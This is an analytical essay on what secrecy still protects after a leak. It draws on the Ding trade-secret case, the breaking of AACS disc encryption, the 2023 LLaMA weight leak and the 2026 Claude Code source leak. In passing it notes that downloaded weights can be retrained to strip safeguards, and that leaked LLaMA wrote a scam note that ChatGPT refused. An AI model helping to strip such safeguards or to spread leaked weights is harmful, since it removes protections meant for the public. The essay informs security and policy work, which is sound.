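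The puzzle-piece argument failed as a legal defense but was partly right about the danger. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), Ding's lawyers pointed to the judge's finding that he never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his startup going. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." A well-funded laboratory with chips and experienced engineers might have gained far more from the same pages. An estimate of the risk therefore depends heavily on the resources of whoever holds the material, even though Ding's resources had little bearing on whether he had stolen a trade secret.

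Chhabria also had to consider what counts as a new theft. At a hearing after the trial, he doubted that Ding had committed another theft in December 2023 by downloading the files from his personal account to his own computer, since Ding already had the information. Prosecutors could have charged each of the earlier uploads separately, because each contained different material. A developer assessing a leak can likewise distinguish another copy of a leaked file, which may add nothing, from another document from the same project, which may supply what the thief was missing.

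### Weights, code and training methods

The table applies these rulings to AI systems. The results are predictions about American law, and a court could see the details differently.

| Situation | Likely legal position | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of people have copied a model's complete weights | The weights are no longer secret, but the person who took them is still liable | Bunner, Underwater Storage |
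| Code appears on an obscure site and few people notice | The code may still be secret | Genovese |
| The harness is public, but the weights and training data are not | The private parts keep their protection | Tewari |
| Papers and patents describe each training technique, but not how the developer combines them | The combination can be secret | Tewari, Ding |
| A competitor's program collects millions of a model's answers | Possibly improper, but uncertain | Compulife |
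| A competitor builds on stolen methods that later become public | A court may ban their use for as long as the theft saved | Winston Research |

Collecting a model's answers is the hardest of these to predict. Compulife's competitors copied the contents of its database, but a model's answers don't contain its weights. Someone who trains another model on those answers could argue that they are only studying a product, which the law permits. The developer would probably rely on its terms of use, as the DVD association relied on Xing's license. The association had trouble with that argument because it had little evidence about who had agreed to the license, and where.

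Publicly available weights can also weaken the legal protection of the training recipe, even if no one steals another file. If researchers can infer some of the methods from those weights, the developer will struggle to show that the researchers obtained them improperly. AI companies have also used copyright takedown notices against leaked files. These notices don't depend on secrecy, but they don't stop people from using ideas they have already learned.

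### Where the analogy fails

Trade secret law is designed to protect the commercial value that information has for its owner, not to protect the public. If every major AI company knows a technique for getting dangerous biological advice out of some models, but very few other people do, the technique might no longer count as a trade secret, because the companies that could profit from it already know it. Keeping it from amateurs could still prevent harm. The California judges took the "relevant people" to be those who could make money from the information, but for a dangerous AI system they are the people who might use it to hurt someone.

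A court may also protect information that poses little danger. The design of an efficient data center may be very valuable to competitors but add little to anyone's ability to build a weapon, so protecting it for years would not make the public safer. An owner therefore can't tell whether secrecy is reducing risk from whether a court protects the secret.

The law also treats people differently depending on how they got the information. A company that discovers a training method independently can use or publish it, while a company that stole the same method can't. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to reward research and punish cheating, but the method is equally dangerous in both companies' hands. So a developer deciding whether to keep guarding it needs to know whether others can discover it, even lawfully.

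A court also can't give orders to people outside its reach. The presumed author of DeCSS lived in Norway, and Elfving declined to decide whether Norwegian law had allowed the author to take the player software apart. Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or beneficiaries are overseas. The US government began using sanctions against trade secret theft in February 2026, under a law passed a few years earlier. In October, according to Voice of America's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), it sanctioned Ding's company and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup investor. Americans may no longer invest in any of the five. Sanctions can make stolen technology less profitable, but they do not recover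 the documents.

Even when a court can reach the thief, most of its remedies come after the theft. It can order payment for lost profits, or keep a competitor off the market until the head start it gained is gone. These remedies work best against a business that gains more from the secret with each sale. Someone who wants a model's help with a single attack needs the stolen material only once, and may be done with it before the owner files suit.

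## AACS, 2007: a system built to survive leaked keys

Lawsuits and dropping the leaked key had both failed to restore DVD copy protection. The studios and electronics companies wanted a system for high-definition films that would keep working after a leak. Eight companies, including Warner Bros, Disney, Sony and Microsoft, developed the Advanced Access Content System (AACS) and set up a body called AACS LA to license it. HD DVD and Blu-ray, rival disc formats that went on sale in 2006, both used it.

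The designers expected hackers to extract keys from some players, so they let the studios make new discs that those keys would not open. AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* made the design public. The films were encrypted with AES, a public standard with too many possible 128-bit keys to try one by one, whereas the DVD system had used a weak, secret cipher that led to its failure.

### From a player's keys to a film

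The computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman followed AACS through 2007 on Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton blog. With some simplification, a player opens a disc as follows:

1. The player holds a few hundred secret device keys, which its manufacturer built in.
2. From these it can compute a few billion processing keys. Each processing key belongs to a group of players, and only they can compute it.
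3. A header on the disc contains many encrypted copies of one secret, each locked with a different processing key. The player finds a copy it can unlock.
4. The unlocked secret gives the player the title key, which is different for each film and unscrambles it.

In a December 2007 talk to the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, Peter Eckersley of EFF explained how a disc shuts out a player. Each player is treated as a leaf on a branching tree. For any branch, and any smaller branch growing from it, there is a processing key that every player on the larger branch can compute except those on the smaller one. If hackers extract one player's keys, AACS LA can issue a new header locked with the key for "everyone on this branch except that player." The compromised player can't open discs with the new header, but the other players on the branch can, without any change. Shutting out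 *r* players takes at most 2*r* − 1 entries in the header, so the header stays short even after many leaks.

Someone with one player's device keys could not calculate the keys that excluded that player. With DVDs, a single leaked key had been enough to work out the others.

In practice, all copies of one version of a software player share the same device keys. Shutting out a hacked copy therefore also shuts out every honest customer on that version until they install an update with new keys.

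### Why one key opened every disc

In December 2006, hackers began publishing title keys they had taken from software players. Each key opened a single film. On February 11, 2007, a member of the Doom9 internet forum who called himself Arnezami extracted a processing key that opened every HD DVD and Blu-ray disc on the market.

Every disc used the same set of 512 processing keys, and each player could compute exactly one of them, so the key Arnezami found was in the header of every disc. Copying software that contained that key did not need device keys.

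The studios could have avoided this by using different sets on different discs, which Felten called "perfectly feasible" in Freedom to Tinker's *AACS: Slow Start on Traitor Tracing*. If they had changed the set every week, a processing key from one week's discs would not have opened the next week's, and Arnezami would have had to extract and publish many keys. Felten did not know why they hadn't, but one of his readers suspected that the studios' production software and procedures were not ready.

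But varying the sets would not have helped for long. Less than two weeks later, another forum member published device keys from WinDVD, a popular software player. Device keys can produce whichever processing key a disc requires, so they would have unlocked the discs anyway.

Only one player in 512 could have computed the leaked key, so AACS LA also knew that Arnezami's player was in that group. If he had needed several keys from different sets, each would have narrowed the search further. But as another reader pointed out, AACS LA hardly needed to trace anyone, because the hackers were openly working on two software players, WinDVD and PowerDVD.

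### The demand letters and Digg

The processing key stayed on a few websites for two months. In April, AACS LA began sending letters telling sites to remove it, as Blogs.Harvard's *AACS starts sending take down notices over Processing Key* (2007) reported. AACS LA claimed that the number itself was a tool for breaking copy protection, which US law prohibits. Thousands of people responded by posting the key, often calling it "09 F9" after its first four characters.

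One of the letters went to Digg, a site where users recommended web pages to each other and voted on them. Freedom to Tinker's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* reports that on May 1, Digg's staff started deleting posts that linked to the key, on the advice of the company's lawyers. Users submitted new ones faster than the staff could remove them, until the whole front page consisted of links to the key. That night Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, promised to stop deleting the posts and published the key himself.

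ABA Journal's *Demand Letters Worsen Alleged Code Violation* cited a New York Times report that the key was spreading through chat rooms and hidden in altered photographs. Felten thought the demand letters had been pointless from the start, because any method that could suppress the 16-byte key would work even better against the copied films, which filled more than a gigabyte and were awkward to share.

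The revolt probably did little to increase copying. People who wrote copying software had been able to find the key since February, and most of those who posted it in May had no use for it except as a protest. AACS LA was also about to replace the key, and the first discs it could not open went on sale three weeks after the revolt. The letters could at best have protected discs already in shops and homes, which the key still opens.

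### Ninety days' notice

In April, AACS LA announced that it had expired the keys of the compromised software players and told customers to download updates. The new discs did not reach shops until May 22, 100 days after Arnezami's discovery.

Most of this delay came from a contract in which AACS LA had promised manufacturers 90 days' notice before it revoked their keys. Richard Doherty, a Microsoft director who worked with AACS LA, said the organization had "the technical means to revoke overnight," according to DVDBack23 (2007), in *AACS LA talks about cracked keys*. The notice period gave manufacturers time to fix their players and get the fix to customers, who would otherwise have bought films they couldn't watch. Halderman estimated that even without the notice period, pressing and shipping new discs would have taken at least several weeks.

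The 90-day delay remained in place after the HD DVD format was discontinued. Under AACS LA's *AACS Adopter Agreement* (2022), if keys shared by many copies of a player leak, AACS LA waits 60 days before issuing the new header, and studios wait another 30 before selling discs that use it. AACS LA can add up to 90 more days if the manufacturer has a workable plan to repair players already sold. Before any of this starts, the manufacturer has 15 days to respond, and it can take the matter to arbitration.

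### SlySoft's other key

People who got early copies of the discs due on sale May 22 found that the leaked keys no longer worked on them. SlySoft, a company in Antigua that sold copying software, then released an update on May 17 that opened the new discs, five days before they went on sale. Engadget's *Newest AACS circumvented* (2007) reported that the update worked on a *Matrix* box set that had shipped early.

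According to Halderman in Freedom to Tinker's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007), SlySoft had already broken into another player and kept quiet about it until AACS LA finished blocking the known keys. AACS LA could identify the new player by studying SlySoft's program, but would then have to wait another 90 days, during which SlySoft could look for the next key, if it didn't already have it.

This was an inference. The Los Angeles Times (2007) called SlySoft's method "anybody's guess," though it favored Halderman's theory. SlySoft had said in February that its approach had little in common with the hackers' published discoveries, according to *SlySoft Releases AnyDVD HD, Cracks HD DVD AACS Protection* (2007). The company never explained further. But a reserve key fits the timing well and would not have required breaking the encryption.

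Felten had analysed this kind of contest four months earlier, in Freedom to Tinker's *AACS: Modeling the Battle* (2007). In his model, L is a disc's commercial lifetime, roughly the period in which it earns most of its money, and C is the average time hackers need to break into another player. If both sides play as well as they can, the studios keep about C/(C + L) of the extra revenue that perfect protection would bring. If a disc sells for twelve weeks and a new break takes four, they keep 4/16, or a quarter. If the break takes a year instead, they keep about 80%. Felten guessed that breaks would take weeks and that discs would sell for months, which would leave the studios with only a small share of that extra revenue.

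If anything, Felten's model was too favorable to the studios. He assumed they could block a key as soon as hackers used it, but in practice they needed more than three months. He also expected hackers to have spare keys only rarely, when they happened to find several in quick succession, but a long wait between updates makes spares much easier to collect.

One reader objected that the model assigns no value to protection that hackers can break immediately, even though studios kept using the DVD system after it was broken. Broken protection still makes copying take some effort, which deters some people. The formula leaves out this benefit, which may have been much of what the studios were paying for.

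### How often new discs were protected

Forum users recorded when each new version of the disc header appeared and when somebody opened it. Some version numbers never reached the shops.

| Header version | First discs on sale | Opened | Protection for new discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 18, 2006 | February 2007 | About 10 months, though hackers opened single films from December |
| 3 | May 22, 2007 | May 17, 2007 | None |
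| 4 | October 2007 | October 30, 2007 | Less than a month |
| 7 | April 6, 2008 | April 11, 2008 | 5 days |
| 8 | August 26, 2008 | August 26, 2008 | None |

The next version appeared in early September 2008, about 470 days after the first replacement. New discs were safe from copying for at most 35 of those days, or about 7% of the time. If we count from Arnezami's discovery, the figure falls to 6%, because the leaked key opened every new disc for the first 100 days.

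Protection lasted longer against people who relied on free tools. Hobbyists did not publish keys for the September 2008 version until March 2009, more than six months later, though SlySoft's customers may well have been copying those discs before then. Keeping a secret can therefore delay some people for months even if it doesn't delay others.

The 7% also slightly understates the benefit, because a film earns most in its first weeks and any protection came at the start. But once someone had copied a film, anyone could download it.

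### The later years

By December 2007, Eckersley was telling his audience that SlySoft broke new headers faster than AACS LA could update them. SlySoft enjoyed the fight, and said in a statement quoted in CDRinfo's *AnyDVD Bypasses Latest AACS Protection* that AACS LA had honoured it as "public enemy number one."

AACS LA, however, told the US Copyright Office in its 2012 *Comments of the Advanced Access Content System Licensing Administrator LLC* that the system had resisted easy hacks, partly because it could shut out compromised keys. AACS LA was arguing against new exemptions from the law on copy protection, so it had a reason to sound confident. Still, the word "easy" may be fair, because copying a Blu-ray disc required a program that somebody kept updating, and lawyers could take legal action against whoever updated it. SlySoft closed in 2016 under legal pressure from AACS LA, although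 its program soon returned under new management, according to TorrentFreak's *AnyDVD Supports UHD Blu-Ray Ripping, While Devices Patch Security Holes*.

For 4K discs, AACS LA introduced a second system and this time kept the specification secret. Chaos Computer Club's *Full AACSess* notes that playing these discs on a computer required one program, PowerDVD, and certain Intel chips with a sealed-off area for secrets. Pirated 4K films still appeared in late 2017. TorrentFreak's *DeUHD Beats ‘New’ AACS 2.1 UHD Blu-ray Disc Protection* reported that when the studios strengthened the system in 2018, a Russian company's copying tool beat the new version in about a month.

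Intel's sealed-off area also had flaws. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how researchers ran PowerDVD on an outdated computer and extracted the keys that the chip uses to prove it is trustworthy. PowerDVD still accepted such machines because many customers would never have installed the necessary fixes. Computer makers took between 37 and 329 days to release fixes after a major flaw became public, according to slides published by IACR, an association of cryptologists. The software maker had to choose between locking out paying customers and leaving its secrets exposed, much as AACS LA had in 2007.

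The contest was still going on in May 2026, when hobbyists in the forum thread *Public KeyDB Disc Submissions* were adding keys for 4K films one disc at a time. The newest header was version 82.

### What an AI developer can replace after a leak

AACS LA had good reason to guard its remaining keys after February 2007, because new discs did not depend on the leaked ones and hackers had to find another. But they needed only one, and AACS LA had to rely on every manufacturer to hide its keys inside products that customers took home. Guarding the remaining keys therefore helped only until someone broke into the next player.

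An AI developer can replace leaked credentials in the same way, but in minutes instead of months. If the developer closes someone's account, though, that person keeps any answers they have already collected and may open another account.

SlySoft's reserve key suggests that after a break-in, the developer should replace every credential the intruder could have reached, not only those it has seen used, because a careful thief may be saving others. It is also safer to replace the rest on a schedule. Under AACS LA's 2022 contract, shared keys expire after about 17 months, whether or not anyone has reported a leak. Frequent replacement inconveniences honest customers whose software has the old credentials built in, so the developer needs to decide before a leak how much notice it will give them.

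Some developers add a watermark, a hidden pattern they can detect with a secret key, to the text or images their models produce. If that key leaks, outsiders may be able to remove the watermark or fake it. The developer can switch to a new key, but it can no longer fully trust the old watermark, even on material produced before the leak.

The nearest equivalent to a new disc is the next model. If the developer trains it from scratch, the leaked weights do not give anyone the new ones, so guarding the new model still makes sense. The case is weaker if the new model is just the leaked one with some extra training, because outsiders then already have most of what went into it.

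The developer can't revoke copied weights. Like the discs sold before May 22, 2007, they will work the same way in ten years as they do today. Encryption would help only if the thief had copied the file in encrypted form and didn't have the key. If that key leaked later, a new key would protect new copies of the file but not the stolen copy.

Age also matters less for a dangerous model than for a film. A studio that protects a new release for three months keeps much of its revenue, even if everybody copies the film afterwards. Delay helps similarly with a model that finds software flaws, if programmers use the time to fix them. If the model can help someone make a biological weapon, a three-month delay helps much less unless people use the time to prepare vaccines or other defences.

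## LLaMA, 2023: the weights escape and the training data does not

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced four language models called LLaMA and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later the weights leaked, and anyone could download them. Meta still withheld the training data, the training code and a version tuned to follow instructions. Within about three months, outsiders had made substitutes for all three, at least for the smaller models.

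### How the weights got out

The four models had 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), Meta's paper on the models, reported that the 13-billion-parameter model beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size, and that it could run on a single graphics chip.

Meta gave researchers the model files instead of keeping the models on its own servers and letting researchers send them questions. It approved applicants case by case, under a license that banned commercial use. Having the files let researchers take the models apart and retrain them, but it also meant that secrecy depended on every recipient, much as AACS LA had depended on every maker of disc players.

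On March 3, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download the file from each other, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that someone asked Meta to add the torrent link to its LLaMA code page. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that engineer Matthew Di Ferrante compared the leaked files with the official ones and found that they matched.

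Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the LLaMA leak the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson conceded that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but said the company still thought its release strategy balanced "responsibility and openness."

### The takedowns and the senators' letter

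Meta tried to get copies removed. The chief executive of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, passed on Meta's request to take down one user's copy and warned others not to upload the weights. In a copyright notice dated March 20, Meta (2023) asked GitHub, where programmers share code, to act against a project called llama-dl. Meta's agent said most copies of the project also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

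The torrent did not depend on either site. The notices probably made the weights harder to find for people who looked only on reputable sites, most of whom would have obeyed the license anyway. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the model was now "in the worst place of all," because it was still fairly closed to the public but open to anyone malicious who looked for it. *Runaway LLaMA*, a DeepLearning.AI article, made the same complaint and cited a Stanford team that was holding back its own version of the model until it had talked to Meta.

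On June 6, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in a letter that Hawley's office published in full in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators accepted that open models help research, but thought Meta should have foreseen the leak and had apparently not assessed the risk. They asked how many people Meta had approved, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers. Of the measures they asked about, only the last could have prevented the leak, and by June it could help only with future models.

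### What Meta still held

The table lists the parts that had not leaked and the first good substitute for each.

| What Meta still held | Substitute | Date in 2023 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A version tuned to follow instructions | Alpaca | March 13 | Under $600, for someone who had the weights |
| The assembled training data | RedPajama | April 17 | Not published |
| The training code | EasyLM, which the OpenLLaMA team wrote | In use by May 3 | Not published |
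| The means to train a 7-billion model from nothing | OpenLLaMA | June 7 | Donated computing, worth perhaps $340,000 |
| Its next models | None, but Meta released Llama 2 itself | July | None to users |

A newly trained language model continues whatever text it is given, so developers usually train it further on examples of requests and good answers before they offer it as a chatbot. Meta had tried this once, briefly, and the largest model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 63.4% to 68.9%.

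Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, did the same at Stanford ten days after the torrent appeared. They started with 175 examples written by people and had an OpenAI model produce 52,000 more, for less than $500. They then trained the smallest LLaMA on these for three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison, their model won 90 times and OpenAI's won 89. The five student authors were the judges and the test covered only single requests, so this doesn't establish that the two models were equally good. But the project shows that anyone who had the weights could cheaply tune them into a useful model.

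The Stanford team published its recipe for Alpaca and argued that, because the recipe was so simple, also releasing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk." This was clearly right for someone with LLaMA and a few hundred dollars, but less so for people who couldn't train or run a model. They could use Alpaca only through the team's online demo, which the team shut down on March 21, citing its cost and poor content filters. The source code stayed public, as The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported. The shutdown therefore cut off the least skilled users but not those who could have rebuilt Alpaca anyway.

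**The training data.** Touvron and colleagues had published a list of LLaMA's data sources and the share of each. Two thirds of the data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from a second collection of web text, public code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes how its team rebuilt the collection from this list. Meta had given each source about one paragraph and had left out details such as which web snapshots it used and exactly how it trained its filter for low-quality pages. The RedPajama team picked five snapshots, trained its own filter, and set the filter's cut-off so that the result was about as large as Meta's. The finished collection had 1.2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

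The public weights made this work easier to check. Together AI's *RedPajama training progress at 440 billion tokens* (2023) explains that the team chose LLaMA as its target partly because it could compare its own models with the original. An owner estimating how long outsiders will need to rebuild a missing part should account for their ability to test their results against the leaked part.

The team's first attempt was a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 3,072 older chips at a US government laboratory. It scored 4.1 points lower than Meta's on a standard set of tests. Weber and colleagues blamed the chips, which forced them to use a less suitable number format, and suspected that they were also missing some details of Meta's data.

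**The training code and the means to train from scratch.** Two researchers at Berkeley, Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, got better results with the same rebuilt data. They used the settings printed in Meta's paper, their own training code and newer chips (OpenLM Research, *OpenLLaMA*). Willison (2023), a programmer who logs AI releases, noted an early version on May 3. The full 7-billion-parameter model dates from June 7 (Featherless, *openlm-research/open_llama_7b*, 2023). It averaged 0.55 on about twenty tests, the same as Meta's, and a 13-billion-parameter version also tied, at 0.57. Because the team used the same data, the gaps in Meta's description were probably not the main reason the earlier model lagged.

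Google and Stability AI donated the computing, so its cost can only be estimated roughly, from Meta's figures. Meta's 7-billion-parameter model took 82,432 chip-hours to train. The Stanford team's bill works out to at most about $4 per hour for the same type of chip, so that run would have cost up to $340,000. The 65-billion-parameter model, which neither project rebuilt, took about a million chip-hours, or up to $4.3 million.

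Those sums leave out Meta's experiments. Touvron and colleagues estimate that Meta used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop LLaMA. That is roughly 7.5 million chip-hours, more than four times what the four final runs needed. Much of the difference presumably went to trial runs, which the imitators could largely skip because they could read in the paper which settings had worked.

Meta had said in the paper that it planned larger models trained on more data. The leak did not include those models, and they would have been far more expensive to match than anything else on the list. They were the only unleaked part that secrecy could still have protected for long, and Meta chose to give them away.

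### Running the models at home

When the weights leaked, the main obstacle to using them was hardware for most people. In a Verge article published on March 8, Stella Biderman, director of the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, said computing demands were the "number one constraint" on using the largest model.

Two days later Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released *llama.cpp* (2023), a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook. He said he had "hacked" it together in an evening. The program stored each number in the weights with less precision, which shrank the smallest model to 4 gigabytes. Willison had that model working on his laptop by March 11 (*Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp*, 2023). Other people soon ran LLaMA on a phone and, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, according to Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your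 Laptop*. At the same precision, the largest model would take up about 39 gigabytes and also fit in the memory of Willison's laptop.

The worked example at the start assumed that a leak does not change anyone's chance of being able to run the weights. With LLaMA that chance rose within a week, because the leak gave thousands of programmers a reason to work on the problem. An owner who relies on expensive hardware as a remaining barrier should expect a leak to weaken it in the same way, although a much larger model would be harder to run on a laptop.

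### Why the missing parts mattered so little

Someone who wanted LLaMA to write scam emails needed the weights, a computer and perhaps $600 worth of tuning. The training data would not have helped. In the terms of the worked example, it was not an ingredient of the harm, so withholding it could not reduce the risk.

Willison (2023), in *RedPajama, a project to create leading open-source models*, attributed the demand for the data to LLaMA's license, which kept law-abiding developers from building products on the model. They needed a model they were allowed to use, whereas a scammer could ignore the license. Keeping the data private may still have spared Meta some copyright trouble. The RedPajama team originally included Books3, a collection of books that Meta had also used, and had to take it down over copyright.

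The rebuilding was also quick because Meta had already published so much. If Meta had kept its data sources, proportions and settings secret, imitators would have had to repeat many of those five months of experiments. Weber and colleagues complain that most reports on leading models reveal little or nothing about the training data. Outsiders could rebuild what this leak left out, but they had a published recipe and the models were of modest size, so the case gives little support to the view that outsiders can always do so.

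### Forecasts of harm, and the record

Several people immediately expected trouble. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told his followers to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued more broadly in his newsletter, which CyberScoop quoted, that nobody knew everything these models could do, so each one that spread widely gave people another chance to find a dangerous ability in it.

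Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton were doubtful. In *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, they pointed out that models "only slightly less capable," such as GPT-J, had been public for years, and that producing disinformation was already very cheap. If so, making it cheaper would change little. They were more worried about models that hold personalized conversations, which can persuade people better than a mass message.

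Their claim about GPT-J holds for the small models but not for the largest. In OpenLM Research's comparison, GPT-J averaged 0.52, against 0.55 and 0.57 for the two smaller LLaMAs. On the MMLU exam, where guessing earns about 25%, GPT-NeoX, another model that was already public, scored 33.6%, the smallest LLaMA 35.1% and the largest 63.4%. So how much capability the leak added depended heavily on which of the four files a person could run, and llama.cpp was quickly making the bigger ones practical.

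The senators had every reason to collect bad examples, but three months later they cited only two uses of LLaMA. Somebody had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had closed its Alpaca demo after it gave false and troubling answers. Their other evidence concerned what the model *could* do. LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son in need of money, a request that ChatGPT refused.

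That is weak evidence of either harm or safety. Nobody can monitor copies on private computers. Scam victims rarely learn whether a program wrote the message, or which one. Well-run influence operations are the least likely to be noticed. From July 2023 people could also lawfully use Meta's newer models, so even a confirmed case of abuse involving a Llama model might not trace back to the leak.

The record makes it unlikely that the leak caused a sudden, visible disaster, and Ladish's forecast suggested something people would notice. But the record is much weaker evidence about a leak today. The largest LLaMA solved 23.7% of a set of short programming exercises on its first try and could not have been much help to anyone breaking into a well-defended network, while a current leading model might be.

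### Meta's release policy since

Guzman (2023), in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, noted that Meta told reporters within days of the leak that it would not give up its open approach to research. In July 2023 it released Llama 2, including versions tuned for chat. The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) contrasts the first LLaMA's research-only license with Llama 2's, which also allowed business use. Meta again kept the training data private, and this time it did not publish a list of sources that others could follow. It evidently saw some value in keeping the data secret even while releasing the weights.

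The policy has since changed twice. On April 8, 2026, Meta introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called a pivot from its earlier strategy. On August 10, the company released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to open a version of Muse Spark within weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

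The larger release came on October 15. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Many developers can use it for free under a license with some commercial limits. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because the weights would be public, and that the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework. In 2023 Meta tried to control the risk by choosing who got the files. It now decides whether a model is safe enough to release to everyone, an approach that doesn't depend on thousands of recipients keeping the weights private. But the decision is just as hard to reverse, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards with further training.

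### Did the leak change Meta's policy?

Llama 2 came out less than five months after the torrent, and the leak was probably part of the reason. It had made the restrictions on the first models largely pointless, and Meta saw how much outsiders would build on its work without being paid. No obvious catastrophe followed, which must have made a wider release easier to defend.

But Meta was already leaning toward open release. Touvron and colleagues wrote before the leak that they had used only public data to make their work "compatible with open-sourcing." On March 6, three days after the torrent appeared, Clark described open access as a niche Meta was trying to exploit to stand out from its competitors. The senators noted in June that Meta's chief AI scientist considered open models key to the company's commercial success.

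The changes in 2026 also suggest that business reasons matter more. Meta moved from closed to open between April and August, and the explanations offered concern competition. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg wanted lower US barriers for open models so that they could compete better with Chinese ones. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2023 leak probably hastened a decision Meta was likely to make anyway, though only people inside the company could confirm that.

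Outsiders who wanted open models, however, may have concluded that spreading the weights had worked. That impression could encourage others to spread leaked material, which is the incentive that worried Judge Elfving in the DVD case. A company that intends to open its later models can weaken the impression by saying so before anything leaks.

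## Claude Code, 2026: the code escapes and the model does not

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its coding assistant. Claude Code is a harness that runs on the customer's computer and connects it to a Claude model. Outsiders got the software but not the model's weights, whereas in the LLaMA case they had the weights and built the missing software themselves.

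### A debugging file in version 2.1.88

Anthropic distributes Claude Code through npm, a public registry from which developers download software. Customers normally receive a compressed version of the program that a person can barely read. Version 2.1.88 also included a source map, a 59.8-megabyte debugging file that connects the compressed program to the original code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that held the complete source code.

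Security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the find on X, and copies spread across GitHub within hours. heise online's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) put the leak at around 1,900 files and more than 512,000 lines.

In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, said that each release involved a few manual steps and that the team had got one of them wrong. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that an early version of the program had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

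### The takedown notice

Late on March 31, Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice naming one copy of the leaked code and nearly 100 forks, which are copies of a project that other users make under their own accounts. But GitHub disabled a network of about 8,100 repositories. Its note published with the notice, quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, said it did this because Anthropic had alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original. GitHub (2025) had given the same reason a year earlier for applying another Anthropic notice to 438 repositories.

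Many of the 8,100 repositories contained no leaked code. Anthropic keeps a public Claude Code page on GitHub for bug reports and fixes, and many developers had forked it. In a statement to TechCrunch, reprinted by Analytics Insight, an Anthropic spokesperson said the leaked copy named in the notice belonged to the same network as those forks. One developer lost a fork in which he had only edited a set of instructions, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Anthropic soon withdrew the notice for everything except one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of what GitHub had disabled, and GitHub restored the rest.

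Copies also survived where such notices have little effect. IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* (2026) found the code on a decentralized code-sharing service and in torrents. In July, *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the source code of eleven coding harnesses, using "a circulated source snapshot" for Claude Code, presumably from the March leak.

The takedown notice may still have strengthened Anthropic's legal position. In the discussion under Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), one reader argued that it would help if Anthropic ever sued a company for using the code, because the company could otherwise ask why Anthropic had never tried to remove it. Trade secret law also requires owners to take reasonable steps to keep their information secret. The threat of a lawsuit might deter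 a rival company, but it would do little to deter an anonymous attacker.

### The overnight rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean programmer and heavy user of Claude Code, woke at 4 a.m. on March 31 to a phone full of messages about the leak. His girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action against him just for having the code. By his own account, in instructkr's *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (2026), he then ported the core features from TypeScript to Python and published the result before sunrise. He used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, with an add-on that ran parallel reviews and kept the AI working until it had checked the result. The project, claw-code, received 50,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in about two hours.

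Jin wrote that his Python version was "not yet a complete one-to-one replacement" and that less of it ran than of the original. Several of the files he described only listed the original's commands and tools or printed a progress summary. Some accounts made the rewrite sound more complete. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a timeline from a company that sells a competing tool, reported that Jin had rewritten "the entire codebase." Jin's repository had also held the leaked code at first, so some of the stars may have been for that code.

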